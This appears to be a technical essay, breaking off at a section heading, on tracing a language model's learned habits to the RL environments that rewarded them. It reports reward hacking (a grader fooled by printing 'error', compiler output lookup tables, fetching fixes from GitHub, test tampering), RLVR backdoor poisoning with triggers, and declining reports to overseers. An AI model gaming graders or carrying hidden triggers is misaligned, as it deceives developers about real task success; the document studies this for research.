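# Tracing a language model's learned behavior to the reinforcement learning environments that taught it

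## Environments, rewards and what it means to teach a behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after pretraining (learning to predict text from a very large corpus) and usually after supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers). The current wave of reinforcement learning began with OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe the method's spread to spreadsheets, web browsing and other office work. A model sometimes comes out of this training with an unwanted habit, such as cheating on tests or putting the same word into every answer. Attribution means finding which part of the training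 caused the habit.

### From task to update

An environment is a set of tasks, usually from one source, together with the program or model that scores the answers. It is the unit that developers add to or remove from a training run. A spreadsheet environment might consist of a simulated spreadsheet application and several hundred tasks, each with a reference solution. Usage varies, and some builders call a single container with one task an environment. Laboratories build some environments themselves and buy others from start-ups and data-labeling companies, often on contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter.

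The model attempts a task several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A rollout may be a page of reasoning that ends in a numerical answer, or several hours of writing code and running commands. A grader gives each rollout a number, called the reward. Some graders are programs that compare an answer with a reference or run a suite of tests, and others are language models that judge the work against a rubric. The training algorithm then computes an update, a small change to the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output), and the updated model makes the next batch of attempts. Developers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

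The cycle repeats many times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Its training took 10,400 updates, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts.

DeepSeek's training algorithm was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each rollout against the other rollouts on the same task. If a group of G rollouts earns rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i receives the advantage

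Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or word fragments) the model wrote in a rollout if that rollout's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing those probabilities.

Suppose a model attempts a programming task four times and only the third attempt passes the tests, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The third attempt's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four had passed or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

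When the rewards in a group are nearly tied, GRPO can still produce large advantages, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.50 give an advantage of 1.73 to the third attempt and −0.58 to the others, the same as if the third had succeeded and the rest had failed. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) makes the general point that under GRPO every group whose rewards vary receives an update on a comparable scale. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) warns that when most rollouts in a group get the same score, the advantages shrink toward zero and the group contributes little, however many of those rollouts were wrong. That is right for exact ties and, in a large group, for the rollouts in the majority, but not for a single rollout whose score differs. Unless the developers set a minimum for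 the standard deviation, a grader that slightly favors some turn of phrase can therefore teach that phrase at full strength on tasks where the attempts are otherwise equal.

### How an environment teaches the wrong thing

In basic GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model reaches the right answer by an unwanted route, or does something unwanted on the way to a proper solution, the update reinforces the whole attempt.

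Many environments let a model earn reward without doing the task, mostly because of honest mistakes. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments containing 2.2 million tasks. Sixty of the environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often through feedback text or error messages. During the run, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some graders rewarded programs that did almost nothing. In an environment where the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format, a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score. In another, where the task was to write a C compiler, one agent used an existing compiler in the workspace to build a table of ready-made outputs. It scored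 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt.

Gaps like these matter most on hard tasks. In OpenSWE, a set of coding tasks on existing software projects, the team removed the published fixes from each project's version history. In one later audit, 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the others 0.05. When nearly all honest attempts fail, they keep the mean low, so an attempt that cheats gets a large positive advantage.

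Someone may also plant a flaw on purpose. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, found that about 200 poisoned items, roughly 2% of a reinforcement learning training set on average, could teach models to drop their safety behavior when a trigger appeared in the prompt and behave normally otherwise. Sabotage and carelessness look much alike to someone tracing the behavior afterwards, because in both cases some training item rewarded it. Intent matters more when the developer decides what to do about the supplier.

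### Traits that appear only under a trigger

The behavior under investigation is called the trait, and investigators measure how often it appears on a fixed set of test prompts. A trait that depends on a trigger can score zero on a reasonable set of prompts if none of them includes the trigger.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that a model can learn misbehavior that standard tests miss, even without an attacker. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of harmless chat and insecure code. Training on insecure code can make a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. On a standard set of such questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the prompt also asked for the answer to be formatted as a Python string, as the coding examples had done, the rate was 22.3%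 with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Further training on 10,000 benign examples did not remove the effect. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the rates may not carry over to reinforcement learning, but standard tests can miss learned behavior there too.

An investigator who asks only the standard questions would find the trait at a rate near zero in both the affected model and a clean one. Every method of attribution starts from either a difference in the trait's rate or examples of the trait, so this investigator would have no starting point. If the trait was taught by accident, test prompts that copy the format and subject matter of the suspect environments are a sensible first try, because the triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found resembled the training data. For example, a model that had learned from poisonous fish recipes misbehaved when a question mentioned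 a fishing trip. A trigger's resemblance to the training data is then also a clue to the source. This approach is much weaker against a deliberate attacker, who can choose an arbitrary trigger.

### What "taught" means

To say that environment E taught trait T is to make a claim about a training run that did not happen: T would be rarer in the final model had E been absent. The size of the claim is the leave-one-out effect,

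effect of E on T = rate of T after training on everything − rate of T after training on everything except E

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, give a formal version for much smaller units. They imagine the run without one use of one training sample and trace the effects through all later updates, including changes in the data the model later generates. Holding that later data fixed would answer a slightly different question.

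Nautiyal ran a small version of the experiment that the definition describes. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned an artificial trait, responding to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT", because some rollouts containing the second word earned a bonus. Training again without the rollouts that earned the bonus lowered the trait's rate by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs with different random seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not lower it in any run. This is about as clean as such evidence gets, though the rate was measured on 20 test prompts, so the smallest drop amounts to three prompts. In a closely related set of runs that differed only in seed, the trait's final rate was 1.00, 0.40 and 0.70. With that much variation between runs, comparing a single run that includes an environment with a single run that omits it could easily mislead.

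There are at least two reasonable ways to leave an environment E out of training, and they can give different answers about what E taught. One is to delete E and keep the run the same length. Zarov and colleagues sampled environments more often while their rewards were changing quickly, with probabilities that sum to one, so deleting E under such a scheme gives its share of the training to the other environments. The comparison is then between E and more of the others, some of which may strengthen or suppress the same trait. The other way is to shorten the run to compensate, but this changes the total amount of training, which may also matter.

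The definition also fits badly when the cause is something missing from training. Over the same run, the model kept refusing harmful actions but became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three test scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing rewarded it, but say that their experiments do not isolate this cause. If they are right, removing environments one at a time would probably not reveal it.

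### Introducing, amplifying and spreading

An environment can raise the rate of a trait in different ways, and the leave-one-out effect lumps them together.

An environment introduces a trait when the model did not have it before. Reinforcement learning is poorly suited to this because it can only reward behavior the model already produces occasionally. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees considered a task useful only if the model passed it at least around 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning does not have this limit because it trains the model to imitate examples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) describes an environment where a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the test that checks the solution. Models learned to cheat from supervised fine-tuning data in which as few as 1% of the examples cheated, and the cheating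 resurfaced during later reinforcement learning.

In that sequence, the fine-tuning data introduced the trait and the environment amplified it, meaning that it made an existing trait more common. Nautiyal's artificial trait has the same history. Ten fine-tuning examples, repeated over 200 steps, had taught the model the link between the two nonsense words before reinforcement learning began. In one of the three runs, the model still produced the trait on about 65% of prompts after the boosted rollouts were gone. A developer who tries to fix such a behavior by removing only the amplifier leaves in place the trait that fine-tuning introduced, and another environment could amplify it again.

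A trait spreads when it appears in contexts unlike the environment's tasks. In OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), for example, a habit of using creature metaphors spread beyond the one optional personality whose training had rewarded it. A trait can spread widely and still stop at some boundary, as happened with the fish recipes.

To tell these roles apart, the investigator also needs to measure how often the trait appeared just before the environment entered the run, and how often it appeared afterwards on prompts that resemble the environment's tasks and on prompts that do not. One environment may have played more than one role.

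### Where to place the blame

Investigators can attribute a learned behavior to a whole training stage, a supplier, an environment, a task or a single rollout. A narrower attribution can allow a narrower repair, but it requires more evidence.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) examines the effect of a whole training stage by comparing two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, on identical tasks. It reports a substantially higher rate of cheating in R1-Zero, which was shaped more by reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to the cheating, but R1-Zero also skipped supervised fine-tuning, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the mathematics tasks from that of the coding tasks.

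It makes sense to blame a supplier when its builders repeat the same mistake. Suppliers often sell one environment to several laboratories, so a flaw may appear in models from different companies. Suppliers often do not know how laboratories use their environments. According to Barber and Denain, laboratories use environments for reinforcement learning and also collect successful rollouts from them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The same environment can therefore influence a model at both stages, and a search of only the reinforcement learning data could miss its influence through fine-tuning.

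The environment is the most practical level at which to trace a behavior, because a developer can drop, fix or withhold it. But the fault may lie in individual tasks or in infrastructure that several environments share. In one public collection of coding tasks that Zarov and colleagues used, 519 of 2,698 tasks (about a fifth) left the finished implementation where the model could reach it. Separately, a family of environments relied on an isolation program that never switched on, because it could not run with the permissions that the shared sandbox platform allowed. In one of these environments, the model submitted a "Rust" database server that launched a server written in Python. Deleting that environment alone would have left the weakness in the others.

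A single rollout is the most exact answer to what taught a behavior, because it contains the behavior that the update reinforced, but it is also the hardest to establish. Adding or removing one of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would ordinarily have an effect too small to distinguish from run-to-run variance, so rollout-level methods mostly estimate a rollout's influence instead of measuring it by retraining.

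The available kinds of evidence answer different questions, and only retraining tests the counterfactual directly.

| Kind of evidence | What investigators do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward records | Compare the scores of rollouts with and without the trait | Did this environment's grader favor the trait? |
| Checkpoint comparison | Measure the trait in copies of the model from different points in training | When did the trait begin or grow? |
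| Retraining with environments removed | Repeat the training without one environment, or without a group of them | Would the trait be rarer without them? |
| Gradient-based attribution | Compare the parameter change that each training item asks for (its gradient) with the change that would strengthen the trait | Which items pushed the model toward the trait? |
| Activation directions | Search rollouts for a pattern in the model's internal state that goes with the trait | Which rollouts carry signs of the trait inside the model? |

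## Reward records that show which environments favored a behavior

Developers who save each rollout with its reward can later check which behaviors scored high. To trace a trait, they compare the rewards of rollouts that show it with those of other attempts at the same task, and look for environments where the rollouts with the trait earned higher rewards. The comparison requires no further training. OpenAI used it in 2026 to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins.

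### The goblin investigation

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time. Their timing alone could not identify the cause, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways.

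Goblin mentions rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found that they clustered among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) included a request for "playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average response without the personality. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. The clustering is still only a correlation, because the prompt might bring out whimsy that the model had learned elsewhere, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than other people do.

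The investigators then turned to the reward records. With help from Codex, a coding agent, they compared outputs from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

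This is the best evidence in the case, because the model trained on these scores. But OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the score difference, and a grader whose scores were unrelated to goblins would still favor them in about half the datasets by chance. If the audit covered 21 datasets, the grader favored goblins in 16 of them, and 16 or more would occur by chance about once in 75 tries. The same proportion across 210 datasets would practically rule out chance. Auditing many reward signals also makes it more likely that one of them will favor goblins by chance, although the clustering had already given investigators a reason to suspect Nerdy.

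The comparison also doesn't show whether the grader rewarded the word itself. A playful answer is more likely to include a goblin, so a grader that rewards playfulness will score goblin answers higher on average even if the word has no effect on the score. An investigator could check by deleting the word from an answer, changing nothing else, and scoring the answer again. The result would affect the repair but not which reward signal to suspect, since the update makes the word more likely either way. A grader that rewards the word needs a narrow fix, while a grader that rewards playfulness will keep favoring whatever tic playful answers contain.

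The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not obviously explain goblins in responses without it. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, both with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same relative proportion, and the company concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. However, the rates would also rise together if something else affected both, such as creature words in shared fine-tuning data.

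OpenAI thinks that fine-tuning data contributed. In its account, rewards for a playful style made creature words more common in rollouts, and some of those rollouts were then used for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model still more likely to use the words. The investigators found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These examples could have fed a feedback loop, but nobody measured how much each round of training increased the use of creature words.

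OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. This changed the prompt but not the model's training. For later training, the company removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

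OpenAI did not report repeating a training run without the Nerdy reward, so there is no measured leave-one-out effect. The evidence linking the reward to the spread of the habit is all correlational, though it is consistent. Because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, even a successor model that never mentioned goblins would not show which change had mattered.

The filter may also be the less effective half of the repair. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that appear in versions of Google's Gemini trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, including blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about the date. For small sets of prompts, having a different model write the example answers removed both traits, while dropping the prompts did not. A single word is much easier to filter than a disposition to blackmail,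 but if a goblin-prone model wrote the remaining examples, they might still pass on some of the habit.

### Comparing rewards within one task

OpenAI was right to compare outputs from the same task. Suppose a model attempts an easy task eight times, mentions goblins in six of the attempts, and earns the reward every time. It then attempts a hard task eight times, mentions goblins in two, and fails every time. Across both tasks, 75% of the attempts that mention goblins earn the reward, against 25% of the others. Yet under GRPO neither task would push the model toward or away from mentioning goblins, because all eight attempts at each task received the same reward.

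Summing the advantages of the rollouts that show the trait follows the training algorithm more closely. Take eight rollouts on one task, four with a reward of 1 and four with a reward of 0. Subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, both 0.5, gives the rewarded rollouts an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If the trait appears in three rewarded rollouts and one unrewarded rollout, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2, which means training pushes the model toward the trait. If it appears in all eight, the sum is zero, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero.

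Adding these sums over all of an environment's tasks accounts for both how strongly and how often its grader favored the trait. An environment with a sum of 0.2 in each of 10,000 groups totals 2,000, while one with a sum of 4 in each of 100 groups totals 400. The share of datasets with a positive difference, such as OpenAI's 76.2%, measures neither strength nor frequency.

Reward records contain little evidence about rare traits. If the model shows a trait in 1% of rollouts and each group has 16 rollouts, only about 15% of groups contain the trait. In an update with 32 questions, the size used for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, that is about five groups. Early in training, when the trait is still rare and the investigator most wants to know where it came from, an environment with a few hundred tasks may not produce enough groups that mix rollouts with and without the trait for a confident comparison.

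### The Price equation

The sum of advantages shows which way an environment pushed a trait, but not how far the trait's rate moved. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived an exact expression for that change in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. The expression is the equation George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. Here the model's outputs take the place of organisms, and each update produces a new generation.

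Let s be the trait score of an output, for example 1 if it contains "goblin" and 0 if it does not. Let P be the probability of a given prompt and output before an update, and P′ the probability afterwards, with the test prompts held fixed. The trait's rate before the update is T = E[s], where E means the average under P. The weight of an output is the factor by which the update changes its probability:

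ω = P′ / P

The average of any quantity after the update equals the average of ω times that quantity before it. Probabilities add up to one both before and after, so E[ω] = 1. If s′ is the output's trait score after the update, the change in the trait's rate is

ΔT = E[ωs′] − E[s] = (E[ωs] − E[s]) + E[ω(s′ − s)]

Because E[ω] = 1, the part in parentheses equals E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is the covariance of ω and s. That gives the Price equation:

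ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω(s′ − s)]

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when the update raises the probability of outputs that have more of the trait. The other term, transmission, covers changes in a given output's trait score. It is zero for any trait that investigators score from the text alone, since an answer that contains "goblin" contains it whichever checkpoint wrote it. Some investigators instead measure a trait as the strength of an internal pattern while the model processes a text. The same text can then score differently after an update, so transmission can be large.

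The eight rollouts from earlier illustrate the selection term if we treat them as the only possible outputs, all equally likely. Suppose one large update multiplies the probability of each rewarded rollout by 1.5 and that of each unrewarded rollout by 0.5.

| Rollouts | Number | Weight ω | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded, with trait | 3 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.5625 |
| Rewarded, without trait | 1 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
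| Unrewarded, with trait | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Unrewarded, without trait | 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

Here E[ωs] is (3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.625 and E[ω]E[s] is 1 × 0.5, so the covariance is 0.125. The trait's rate rises by that amount, from 0.5 to 0.625. Real updates are much smaller. With weights of 1.01 and 0.99, the rate would rise by 0.0025, and a large change would need many updates in the same direction.

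For a trait that is either present or absent, the selection term can also be written as

Cov(ω, s) = T(1 − T)(W₁ − W₀)

where W₁ is the average weight of outputs with the trait and W₀ the average weight of outputs without it. In the example these are 1.25 and 0.75, and 0.25 × 0.5 is again 0.125. With the same difference in weights and a starting rate of 1%, the rate would rise by only about 0.005. The starting point therefore matters a great deal, and Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simplified model to study how a language model's condition before reinforcement learning shapes the outcome, including what the post calls "rich-get-richer dynamics".

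The same formula helps interpret OpenAI's parallel curves. When a trait is rare, 1 − T is close to 1, so the relative growth ΔT / T is roughly W₁ − W₀, whatever the rate. If training made creature words more likely by the same factor with and without the Nerdy prompt, mentions would grow by the same proportion in both conditions, as they did. This is consistent with the habit having transferred, but also with any other cause that raised the words' probability by the same factor in both.

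### Traits that ride along with the reward

A trait can become more common under selection even when the reward does not depend on it. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" and compare it to an experiment by Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist who began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

The researchers' simplest test was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The chance of a reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality, and the researchers made the trait either more or less common among good answers. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more frequent when it was more common among good answers and less frequent when it was less common among them, even though rewards were never based on the trait.

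In the language model experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on arithmetic questions with four answer choices. Only a correct answer earned a reward. Each prompt included a hint, such as a user's guess that the answer was B, except in one condition with no hints. In the other five conditions, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. The researchers trained three models with different seeds in each condition. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question.

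The trait was deference to wrong hints. The researchers gave each model 512 test questions, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the other conditions, the hints had almost no effect.

The split follows from the average rewards. Suppose a model cannot do the sums and guesses whenever it ignores the hint. When the hint is correct, following it earns 1 and ignoring it earns 0. When the hint is wrong, following it earns 0 and ignoring it earns 1/3 on average. Compared with ignoring hints, following them raises the average reward per question by 0.33 if hints are right half the time, leaves it unchanged if they are right 25% of the time, and lowers it by 0.2 if they are right 10% of the time.

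A grader with no flaw thus taught a bad habit. An investigator who read its code would find nothing wrong, because the fault lay in the prompts. Reward records could reveal the fault if the investigator averaged the differences in reward. Because the hints were right half the time, following them earned more reward on only half the questions, so a count of questions with a positive difference would look like chance.

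This habit is only partly hitchhiking, because following a good hint can earn the reward. Floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame, and the simulation is closer to that case.

In the hint experiment, the change calculated with the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured change, averaged over seeds. This is a weak test of theory because the equation is true by definition for a trait in the text. The experiment mainly confirms that about a thousand sampled responses per update for each version of the hint are enough to estimate the covariance. Soubki and colleagues say that the equation accounts for changes but does not forecast them, since calculating ω requires the models from both before and after the update.

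A second experiment tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model while it trained on school mathematics problems. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features. Before training, five were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five had almost no relation to correctness. Over 20 updates, the features associated with correct answers generally became stronger and those associated with wrong answers generally became weaker. Nearly all of this change came in the first three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving afterwards. Reward records from the start of training may therefore show which way a trait will change but not by how much.

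Transmission also mattered for some of these internal traits. When training could alter every layer of the network, one feature weakened by about 0.05 over the first three updates in all three runs. Selection favored the feature by about 0.10, but the internal response to the same text weakened by about 0.15. An investigator who looked only at the net change would have concluded that training selected against the feature.

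The method works best when the two models are similar. In those first three updates, the model changed so much that 512 sampled responses carried about as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. If developers save checkpoints hundreds of updates apart, the weights may be too uneven to use. In the first version of the experiment, Soubki and colleagues compared every pair of neighboring models and generated 30,720 responses per run for the measurements, six times as many as the run used for training.

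### Apollo's Trait Selection Decomposition

In early December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal account of the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to give researchers quantities they can measure and compare in a debate that has so far relied mostly on qualitative argument. The researchers tested it on a range of models and reinforcement learning pipelines.

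Apollo Research wants to know which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the root cause. This is close to asking which environments taught a trait, but how much its framework helps with that question depends on whether developers can match the pressures it measures to particular environments.

### Dividing the change among environments

Each run by Soubki and colleagues used a single kind of task. In a frontier run, one update may combine rollouts from many environments. ω then reflects their combined effect, so the covariance gives the total change in the trait but not how much each environment contributed.

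For a small update, the effects roughly add up. If δ_A is the relative change in an output's probability that environment A's rollouts would have caused by themselves, and δ_B the same for environment B, then ω is approximately 1 + δ_A + δ_B and

Cov(ω, s) ≈ Cov(δ_A, s) + Cov(δ_B, s)

But the reward records don't contain δ_A, which concerns the probability of outputs on the test prompts. Calculating it requires the gradient from A's rollouts. Even with the gradients, it may not be possible to separate the environments' shares cleanly. Many developers cap the size of the combined gradient, as Soubki and colleagues did in the hint experiment. When the cap applies, a large gradient from one environment shrinks the contribution of every other environment in the same update.

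The order of events over a whole run further complicates dividing credit between environments. Suppose environment A raises a trait's rate from 0.1% to 10%, and environment B's grader has always favored the trait mildly. At 0.1%, so few of B's rollouts show the trait that B barely reinforces it. At 10%, the factor T(1 − T) is about 90 times as large, and B's groups contain many more rollouts that show the trait and earn slightly more reward. B's records might then account for most of the trait's final rate, although the trait would have stayed rare without A.

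### Whether the trait carries over

Reward records cover only the tasks in the environment, so they can't show whether a behavior has spread to other tasks. An environment might reward creature metaphors in thousands of stories without affecting how the model answers a tax question. OpenAI therefore also tracked mentions of goblins without the Nerdy prompt to see whether they were spreading.

Toy models of behavioral selection put this transfer into the mathematics. *Physics of RL*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, asks when training will produce a model that habitually reasons about how to obtain reward. It sorts rollouts into those that reason this way and those that do not. In each environment, the model's expected reward is

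p × (average reward with the trait) + (1 − p) × (average reward without it)

where p is the trait's rate. The difference between the two averages plays the same role as the within-task comparison of reward records. A positive difference raises p, but practice also improves the rollouts without the trait, so the difference can shrink or vanish before the trait becomes common. Investigators who look only at late records could then miss the period in which training favored the trait.

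In this model, training in one environment also changes p in others. Puria (2026) writes in *Puria's Shortform* that a language model's tendency to act on a motivation spreads to other kinds of task according to how similar they are. The trait can therefore grow in an environment whose records show no reward for it. *Physics of RL* finds that adding more varied environments makes the trait more likely to win out, even from a very low starting rate, when reasoning about reward carries over well and task-specific skills do not.

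The toy model does not determine how much real traits transfer. It also assumes that contributions from different environments are additive and that every rollout either has the trait or lacks it. The post describes the model's assumptions as strong and unrealistic. It proposes experiments on simple language models, where researchers can measure, and perhaps set, the reward difference, the speed of learning and the amount of transfer, before anyone tries to measure them in a frontier run.

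## Comparing checkpoints to find when a behavior began

Reward records cover what a model did inside its training environments. To find when its behavior changed elsewhere, investigators run the same test on every checkpoint saved during the run and plot the trait's rate against training time, with error bars. The point where the rate starts to rise is the trait's onset. The training under way at that point is the main candidate for the cause. Anything added to the run later cannot have started the trait, although it may have amplified it.

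### Locating the onset

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, suits this method because the institute publishes checkpoints from every stage of training. The LessWrong post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* uses these checkpoints to track evaluation awareness, meaning that the model's written reasoning raises the possibility of a test. Each checkpoint responded eight times to each of 444 harmful or adversarial requests, and another language model judged the reasoning for evaluation awareness.

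At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the reasoning showed evaluation awareness. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning. It dropped sharply after direct preference optimization (DPO), a stage that trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then rose by about half over ten checkpoints of reinforcement learning. The data explain the high rate during fine-tuning. In a sample of 6,735 safety prompts, 21% of the example answers written by DeepSeek-R1 showed evaluation awareness. The drop after DPO is harder to explain, because 8% of the preferred answers to the same prompts showed the trait and only 1.6% of the rejected ones did, so DPO should have encouraged it.

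If a behavior's rate only ever rises, an investigator with 64 checkpoints can find its onset in six tests with a binary search, testing the middle checkpoint and discarding half of the remainder each time. This trait's rate rose twice in Olmo 3, so it has no single onset, and the search could settle on either rise.

Gaps between checkpoints can also lead researchers to attribute a behavior to the wrong training stage. The post's charts show evaluation awareness at about 1% at the end of pretraining and about 15% just before supervised fine-tuning began. Most of that jump seems to come from an intermediate stage that trains the model on long documents. Changing the judge model between checkpoints can also make a behavior appear to begin when it didn't. An early version of the project used three judge models for different stages, which made the stages hard to compare, and the published results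 use one.

Error bars need some care because attempts at the same prompt tend to agree. If n attempts come in groups of m per prompt, and the correlation within a group is ρ, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. Most points in the Olmo charts rest on 800 attempts, but the effective number is about 200, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. At a measured rate of 20%, the 95% margin is then about 5.5 percentage points, twice what 800 independent attempts would give.

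A rare trait can also grow for a long time before a test detects it. If 400 independent attempts produce no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. Under the selection formula from the Price equation, steady pressure moves a trait's log-odds, log(T / (1 − T)), by about the same amount at each update. The trait therefore takes about as many updates to grow from 0.01% to 1% as from 1% to 50%. An investigator who sees only the growth from 1% to 50% may blame an environment that was added halfway through the trait's growth.

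### Phased and mixed training

Suppose a model trains for 3,000 updates on three environments and shows the trait at the rates below on a test of 400 prompts. One version of the run introduces the environments in phases, and the other mixes all three in every update.

| Updates completed | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait rate | 1% | 1% | 12% | 25% | 25% | 26% |
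| Phased run, environment in use | A | A | B | B | C | C |
| Mixed run, environments in use | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

In the phased run, the trait first appears during B's phase, so B is the likely source, and C, which came later, cannot have started it. A may still have contributed by leaving the model more receptive to B. In the mixed run, the curve dates the onset just as well, but the date alone doesn't show which environment was responsible, because all three were in use before, during and after the onset.

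The mix does vary a little from one update to the next, and this variation is potentially useful. If an update draws 32 questions at random from three equally likely environments, B's share averages 33% with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. An investigator could measure the change in the trait at every update and fit

ΔT = a × (share of A) + b × (share of B) + c × (share of C) + noise

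If B taught the trait, updates with more of B should raise the trait more, and b should be clearly larger than the other two coefficients. If the shares were the same in every update, no amount of data could separate the three.

However, the effect is tiny. The trait in the table gained 24 points over 1,000 updates, an average of 0.024 points per update. If all of that came from B, an update with one standard deviation more of B than usual would add only about 0.006 extra points. Testing two neighboring checkpoints on 1,000 fresh responses each, at a rate of around 10%, gives a standard error of about 1.3 points on the difference between them, which is far larger than the effect.

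The method of Soubki and colleagues is much more precise because it scores the same responses under both models. Its error is roughly the standard deviation of the weights ω times the standard deviation of the trait, divided by the square root of the number of responses. If the weights vary by 5%, the error is about 0.05 points, and b would be two standard errors above zero with about 250 updates. With 3,200 questions per update, the shares would vary only a tenth as much, and the same test would take about 25,000 updates.

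Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume a checkpoint at every update, weights far more even than those Soubki and colleagues saw early in their second experiment, and no variation between batches in how strongly B teaches the trait. Most optimizers also carry part of each gradient forward into later updates, which blurs the timing. The shares must also vary for reasons unrelated to the trait. If sampling depends on the rewards, as in the scheme Zarov and colleagues used, B's share might rise just when the model is changing for other reasons. Developers could avoid this by varying the mix at random. Even then, they could trace the trait only to an environment or a training step. In Nautiyal's small experiment, a gradient-based method recovered which steps had mattered but not which rollouts.

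### Comparing whole training stages

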